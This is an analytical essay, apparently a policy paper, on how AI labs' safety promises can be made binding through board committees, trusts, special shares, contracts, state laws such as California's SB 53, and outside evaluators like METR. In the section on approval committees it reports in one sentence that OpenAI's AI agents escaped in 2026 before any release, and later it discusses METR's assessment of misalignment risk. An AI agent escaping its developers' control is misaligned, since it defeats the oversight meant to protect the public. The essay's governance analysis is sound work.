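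Supplying chips to a lab does not give a company the power to elect the lab's directors or release a model that the board has withheld. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they would have to persuade its directors to change a decision. They also compete to supply Anthropic, which weakens a threat by either to cut off supply. Safe Superintelligence is more exposed to such pressure because it relies on Nvidia for both money and processors.

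This pressure may also be stronger against a pause in training than against a delayed release. A lab that holds back a finished model for testing can keep renting computers to run its older models and train the next one, but if it stops a large training run, it may suddenly need far fewer computers, and its supplier will notice immediately.

Profit caps have another weakness, which would remain even if investors had no other way to make money. In an example from Weiss, two shareholders own equal halves of a company worth $100 million, and each can veto a proposed safety feature. The feature is equally likely to prevent expensive lawsuits, raising the company's value to $120 million, or to cost more than it saves, reducing the value to $90 million. On average, the company would be worth $105 million with the feature, so a shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and agrees to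 it.

If the other shareholder's payout is capped at $50 million, he receives that amount when the feature succeeds, even though his half is worth $60 million. If it fails, he receives $45 million. He expects to lose $2.5 million, so he vetoes a feature that would have been good for both the company and society, unless he cares enough about the public to accept the loss. With a cap of $5 million, he would receive the same amount either way, and a cap of $500 million would never affect him. OpenAI capped some investors' profits at up to 100 times what they had put in, which critics thought too high to matter. SoftBank's insistence on removing the cap suggests that some investors expected it to cost them money.

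### Competitors who do not wait

Competition weakens the case for using a formal control right. Suppose a lab can prevent some harm by delaying a model for six months, but there is an 80% chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The delay prevents only a fifth of the harm on average, but the lab loses all its sales of the model for those six months. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because unguarded companies will rush to take up whatever the guarded ones abandon. They add that a lab's engineers can take an abandoned project to another company or start one of their own.

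Their argument is overstated for some dangers. If a lab is well ahead of the others, or if its model has an unusual flaw, competitors may not reproduce the harm for a long time. A delay also gives governments and software companies time to prepare, and a lab that refuses to sell a dangerous model at least does not add to the harm itself. But the argument is persuasive in a boardroom because nobody there can prove how close the competitors are.

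OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. That rule should stop them from giving in to funding pressure alone, but a director can still argue that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally. The argument is weaker against a rule that binds every lab, because competitors would have to wait too.

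### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. They were mainly responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged harmful to it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

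The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. By the board's account, in 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would devastate the local economy. The directors apparently won without going to court.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its parent, Unilever, quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it also reported disappointing results at about that time. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and one of these funds, in New York, held $111 million of its shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by transferring the rights to sell the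 ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever, which promised in a settlement to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. A later amendment added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. More lawsuits followed. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors, counting years already served. Three of them, including the chair, lost their seats, and the others resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

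Fried and Reiter read this as a case of guardians doing too much. The board also controlled a policy but not the assets. It could object to a license, but Unilever owned the business and could transfer the Israeli part of it. OpenAI's nonprofit is better protected, since it appoints every director and must approve any sale of the company. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors but cannot veto a sale.

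Twenty quiet years at Ben & Jerry's do not suggest that a lab's guardians would get as long, because a lab depends more on its investors and staff. Unilever was rich enough to absorb a dispute over a small subsidiary, and Ben & Jerry's did not have to sell shares every year to keep making ice cream. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for computers would face its investors' anger much sooner. AI researchers might also stop a lab's work by moving to a competitor, which a few hundred ice cream makers could not have done.

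### Foundations and other public benefit companies

Denmark offers a more encouraging precedent. Foundations control several of its best-known companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Amoral Drift* reports, without giving figures, that studies have found foundation-owned companies relatively profitable. Some studies suggest that a foundation protects its purpose better when its directors are separate from the company's managers. Others suggest that these companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners.

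Anthropic does better than OpenAI on separation, because none of its trustees sits on the company's board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's company board. Anthropic may do worse on commitment. *Amoral Drift* doubts that trustees with one-year terms will come to feel like owners, although the trust's chair has served since 2023.

These foundations, however, mostly want their companies to make money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to support research, diabetes care in hospitals and other good causes, and it needs the company's dividends to pay for them. In the United States, a trust with about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey uses its income to run a school, which has more to spend when Hershey earns more. These examples show that owners whom investors cannot remove can run a profitable company for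 a long time, but not what those owners would do if the mission required the company to give up $5 billion in sales. Novo Nordisk and Hershey also send money to their foundations, whereas the largest AI labs have needed money from investors.

Companies whose mission conflicts with profit often avoid outside investors. Fried and Reiter cite the engineering group Bosch, the clothing company Patagonia and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An AI lab could do this only if it could pay for its computers out of donations or sales.

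Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have a short record. A study that Weiss cites counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. Nobody appears to have counted how many PBCs later went public, were sold or gave up the status. The insurance startup Lemonade and Anthropic both went public as PBCs, so stock market investors will accept the form. Lemonade's experience is weak evidence of how a lab would behave, because an insurer rarely has to choose between its public benefit and a product worth billions. MPower Financing remained a PBC, but its lenders gained the right to choose most of its board. xAI gave up PBC status shortly before a $6 billion funding round.

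### What a right can achieve before a fight

Open conflicts are a poor sample of how formal rights work. If a committee's veto persuades managers to finish testing before they ask for approval, there is no confrontation to report. Ben & Jerry's board may have saved a factory this way. Fried and Reiter similarly claim that the trust's directors at Anthropic will avoid provoking investors who could use the shareholders' power to end the trust. A veto over releases could deter managers in the same way.

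Suppose a delay would cost managers D, and fighting it would cost them C in lawsuits, resignations and bad publicity, with a probability q of winning. A fight saves them qD on average, so it is worth starting only if D is greater than C / q. If a fight costs $300 million and the managers expect to win 60% of the time, they will accept any delay that costs less than $500 million. If a written veto reduces their chance of winning to 20%, they will accept delays that cost up to $1.5 billion. The veto therefore gives the committee more influence over these delays, even though it might lose a fight over a more costly one.

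On this reasoning, formal rights should produce many modest delays and fail mainly when the stakes are very high. OpenAI's record fits so far. Management accepted the two delays that the safety committee formally requested, while the attempt to remove Altman failed. However, those delays may have done the company little harm.

If labs kept records of when managers wanted to release each model, what the delay cost and what changed after the committee's questions, outsiders could see whether the committee's power had made any difference. They could also compare labs that have such a committee with labs that don't. Share prices could provide more evidence, since Weiss expects investors to pay less when outsiders hold the control that investors would normally have. A discount on Anthropic's shares would suggest that investors believe the trust may one day cost them money, but it would be hard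 to measure without an otherwise identical lab to compare. The most convincing evidence would be a release that managers wanted and the guardians held back for months at a cost of several billion dollars.

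## Which provisions would let someone enforce a lab's safety promise?

Managers are more likely to accept a delay if they expect to lose a dispute over it. A lab can strengthen that expectation by defining a guardian's powers precisely, protecting the guardian from dismissal and giving someone outside the company the right to go to court. Nine kinds of provision could help, but none meets all five tests of a binding commitment, so a lab would have to combine several.

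| Provision | Who can use it | Tests it can meet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval right for a named body | The body, or whoever holds the right for it | Power; independence, if its members own no shares | Delays, some of them mistaken |
| Trust or special share | The trustees or the shareholder | Independence; durability | Investors may pay less for shares |
| High vote for amendment | Shareholders with enough votes to block a change | Durability | Errors in the charter are hard to fix |
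| Publication of agreements | Anyone who reads them | None alone | Less privacy in negotiations |
| Time limit on founder control | Nobody; it takes effect by itself | Durability, if a guardian inherits the votes | A cautious founder loses protection too |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | The attorney general | Outside enforcement; durability | Exposure to politics |
| Contract with a third party | The other party | Outside enforcement | Less freedom to change plans |
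| Securities law | Investors; federal regulators | Outside enforcement, by regulators | Lawsuits and vaguer statements |
| Frontier AI laws | State attorneys general | Outside enforcement; some access to information | Paperwork and vaguer policies |

### A committee whose approval the lab needs

A committee has more power if it must approve each release than if it can only object, because when approval is required, managers who are slow to send test results delay their own product.

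OpenAI's AI agents escaped in 2026 before any release, so the committee's right to refuse a release should also cover large training runs and risky tests. The committee needs its own staff to check what managers tell it. To limit the harm from a mistaken refusal, each refusal could lapse after 60 days unless the committee renews it and explains why in writing.

A board committee usually cannot sue if managers ignore it, so a separate legal body should hold the right to enforce the safety promise. The OpenAI Foundation has a contract with OpenAI for this purpose. xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) have no nonprofit parent, but each could sign a similar contract with a trust or a university.

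Few AI companies have publicly promised anything like this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the group SaferAI rated the policies on catastrophic risk that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each policy on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and two others checked the results.

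Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. xAI scored 16%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies could improve a great deal by copying existing policies. One that adopted the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this best-policy score was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%.

Only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver had policies that gave the board or one of its committees final authority over management. Both scored 90% on board oversight, while nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination". Anthropic earned 75% on a separate criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, because it has a trust, but its policy only required the company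 to consult and inform the trustees.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's board can overrule management under ordinary corporate law, even if the company's policy doesn't say so. Anthropic has also since replaced the version that SaferAI rated. SaferAI helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its policy. It did not rate Thinking Machines or SSI.

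xAI's record shows what can happen to a promise that nobody enforces. Its policy committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually publish them. Between February and August 2025 it also replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments and dropped a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

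### Protecting the committee from the founder

A single special share can stop a founder from abolishing the committee. It pays no dividend, but its holder must consent before anyone changes the committee's powers or membership. OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T stock already protect the right to choose directors this way. The holder should not be able to sell the share, and the charter should name a successor in case the holder closes down.

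Investors may want a discount for accepting such a provision. If Thinking Machines raised $5 billion and investors paid 2% less for each share, the company would have to issue about $100 million worth of extra shares, diluting the founders and earlier investors. That is a lot for a startup but small compared with the sales it might lose in a six-month delay.

A high vote for amendment protects less than it seems to if the founder has supervoting shares. Suppose a charter requires a fraction t of all votes, and the founder's shares carry w votes each. The founder can pass the amendment alone with a fraction of the shares equal to

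t / (t + w(1 − t)).

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs 29% of the shares to meet an 80% threshold and 47% to meet a 90% threshold. At SpaceX, an 80% threshold would not restrain Elon Musk, who has about 82% of the votes. A 90% threshold would require him to win more than two-fifths of the remaining votes. Counting one vote per share for safety amendments would be simpler and would also work at Thinking Machines.

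High voting thresholds for amending the charter should protect the committee's existence and powers, but not technical details. A definition of a dangerous model written in 2023 might be badly out of date by now, and if a high threshold protected it, correcting it would take a nearly unanimous vote.

These provisions don't help if a private voting or trust agreement overrides them. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well AI companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public". A lab could write into its charter that no voting agreement or trust amendment takes effect until the company publishes it. The parties to a secret agreement would then have trouble enforcing it.

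A time limit on supervoting shares, such as the seven years that pension funds requested at SpaceX, ends the founder's control even if the founder objects. But if the extra votes disappear, power passes to ordinary shareholders, who may care less about safety than the founder did. A lab could instead give a trust the founder's right to elect directors. Thinking Machines' charter could similarly give a trust Mira Murati's extra board votes when she leaves.

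### Promises that outsiders can take to court

California and Delaware had an unusual advantage in negotiating with OpenAI because its nonprofit parent held charitable assets that both states had a duty to protect. The newer labs have no such assets. A state could still obtain enforceable safety terms by settling an investigation into one of them, and xAI has faced several over Grok's output. The state could improve on OpenAI's agreement by requiring the lab to get its consent for changes, whereas California mostly has a right to notice, and by setting a penalty for each breach in advance.

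A lab can also make its promise to a private party. For example, xAI could agree with a university that it will not release a model without an independent committee's approval, and the university could provide some of the testing in return. If xAI broke the agreement, the university could sue, but it might have lost almost no money, so ordinary damages would achieve little. The contract should therefore say that the university may ask a judge to block the release, though the judge could refuse.

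The choice of partner matters because the parties to a contract can usually agree to cancel it. A chip supplier that profits from the lab's growth might agree as soon as the promise became expensive to keep. A university has less reason to agree, unless it depends on the lab's donations. Ben & Jerry's independent directors used their agreement with Unilever to win payments for charities, but they could not stop Unilever from transferring the disputed business.

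Securities law applies even to companies that have made no special promise. Listed companies face claims over their registration statements. Rule 10b-5, a broader federal rule, also covers later statements and private sales of shares, so it applies to Thinking Machines and SSI. Investors suing under that rule must show that the company lied or was reckless, that they relied on the statement and that they lost money. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue without proving that any investor lost money.

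Securities law can punish a lab for lying about a safeguard but doesn't require it to have one. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, and SSI's plan to keep safety ahead of capabilities would probably count as one. A statement that a committee approved every model released this year would be much easier to test. But a company can avoid liability by making no such statement, or by announcing that it has changed its policy.

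### What three state laws make enforceable

California, New York and Illinois now treat some of a lab's own safety promises as legal duties. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

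| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
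| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

A lab could use these laws to strengthen its structure. If its framework said that no model may be released without the safety committee's approval, a chief executive who ignored the committee would be breaking state law. The lab can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, a requirement that would now apply to edits like those xAI made quietly in 2025.

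The penalties are too small to deter a large company by themselves. When all three laws apply in full, a first violation could cost $3 million, or 0.06% of the $5 billion in sales that a long delay might cost. Late amendments reduced California's maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53 also doesn't expressly let the attorney general block a release. The attorney general can seek penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a framework. But a framework that says only what a developer "may" do is hard to breach, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to use that word wherever they can.

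California's whistleblower rules may matter more than the fines. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports and share them at least every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This would help directors learn of a danger the chief executive had kept from them. At xAI, though, the rule may cover only the subsidiary's directors, whom SpaceX chooses.

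The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large private developer to file the names of everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a listed company, the threshold is 50%. Musk owns less than half of SpaceX's shares, so the filing might not name him even though he controls the company. The act lets a new state office write more detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

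Illinois is the first state to require the audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and has them assess whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the developer's framework. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still get a clean report.

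None of the three laws lets a member of the public sue a lab for breaking its framework. The attorneys general don't share in the labs' profits, but they have to notice a violation and decide it is worth pursuing.

### Whether the laws reach the newer labs

All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

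xAI is very probably a large frontier developer. SpaceX's revenue counts towards the threshold because SpaceX owns the company, and xAI trains its models in some of the world's largest data centers.

SSI has no product on sale, so it almost certainly falls below the $500 million revenue threshold. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and its minority stake does not suggest control. Thinking Machines has not published its revenue, but nothing indicates that it is close to the threshold.

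Either lab could pass the computing threshold much sooner. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, and 300,000 chips would reach it in about four. The gigawatt of Nvidia systems that Thinking Machines plans to deploy could contain several hundred thousand chips.

In California, a smaller developer that crosses only the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each frontier model it releases. It does not need a framework, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, but the whistleblower protections cover its safety staff. Those protections could be the most useful part of the law if SSI trained a very powerful model and kept it private, as its founders first planned.

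The computing threshold may also miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He said public estimates have typically been too high, so outsiders may not know which models the laws cover. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

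### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators can give directors and regulators information that does not come from management, but in June 2026 their freedom to publish it was still limited. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post (METR, 2026). None of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated had promised to let evaluators publish without interference.

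On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the findings concern a model about to launch.

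METR's earlier work suggests what such access can achieve. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

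This access satisfies the information test better than any charter provision. But METR cannot stop a release, and a lab that dislikes its findings might not renew the arrangement. A lab could reduce that risk by committing to several years of access in a contract and sending each report directly to the committee that approves releases. xAI, Thinking Machines and SSI do not appear to have announced comparable agreements.

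### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

Some nonprofits have asked a court to act without waiting for a lab to break a promise. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to a Claims Journal report that month, the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit does not name Thinking Machines or SSI.

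Private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the conduct it challenges. That may help the nonprofits, but they still have to persuade a judge that developing the models is an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. A chief executive's warning is evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it isn't a promise to stop. No court appears to have ruled by early December.

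A narrower suit might have a better chance. If a lab broke its published framework, a nonprofit could argue that violating SB 53 was an unlawful business practice and ask for an injunction. The lab would answer that the legislature had left enforcement to the attorney general. But SB 53 expressly reserves only suits for civil penalties to the attorney general, so a judge could agree with either side.

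### Mistaken guardians, faster rivals and public rules

A guardian with a veto will sometimes be wrong. Suppose five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a committee catches four of them but also delays 10% of the 95 safe ones. On average, it holds back 13.5 models to stop four dangerous ones. The veto is worth having if the harm from one dangerous model is more than about 3.4 times the cost of one delay. If a delay costs society $5 billion, the harm must exceed roughly $17 billion. A veto over music software would probably fail that test, but a veto over models that could help with biological weapons might pass it easily.

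Suppose instead that managers have captured the committee, so it catches only one of the five dangerous models and delays 2% of the safe ones. The company loses little, but four dangerous models reach the public with the committee's approval, which may reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. Fixed terms, separate staff and published reasons for each decision would make capture harder. The risk would remain, because people who understand the models well often have friends at the labs, used to work there or will work there later.

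Weiss adds that an unusual structure may deter the investors and researchers a startup needs, and society would then lose useful technology as well as risky products. Anthropic's investors accepted its trust when the company listed, so such a structure does not always deter investors. A startup with a weaker product might find it harder to attract them.

Labs' fear of losing ground to less careful rivals already shapes their published frameworks. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues rated allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed similar capabilities without them, and Google DeepMind and Meta also measured some risks against what others had released. If each company follows the least careful one, all their standards can fall. A lab could keep such an exception but let its safety committee decide when it applies, since managers will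 usually be the first to believe a rival has caught up.

Public rules deal with this problem better because they also bind competitors and a founder cannot repeal them. But they depend on politics. In January 2026, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act, after a White House order aimed at curbing such state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

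The three state laws also leave the most important choices to the labs. They require frameworks to describe "internal governance practices", but they don't require that anyone be able to overrule the chief executive, and they don't set a limit on acceptable risk. A charter or contract therefore still determines who can stop a release. States could narrow this gap by requiring each framework to state who can stop a release and who can remove that person or body. Illinois's auditors could check this information starting in 2028.
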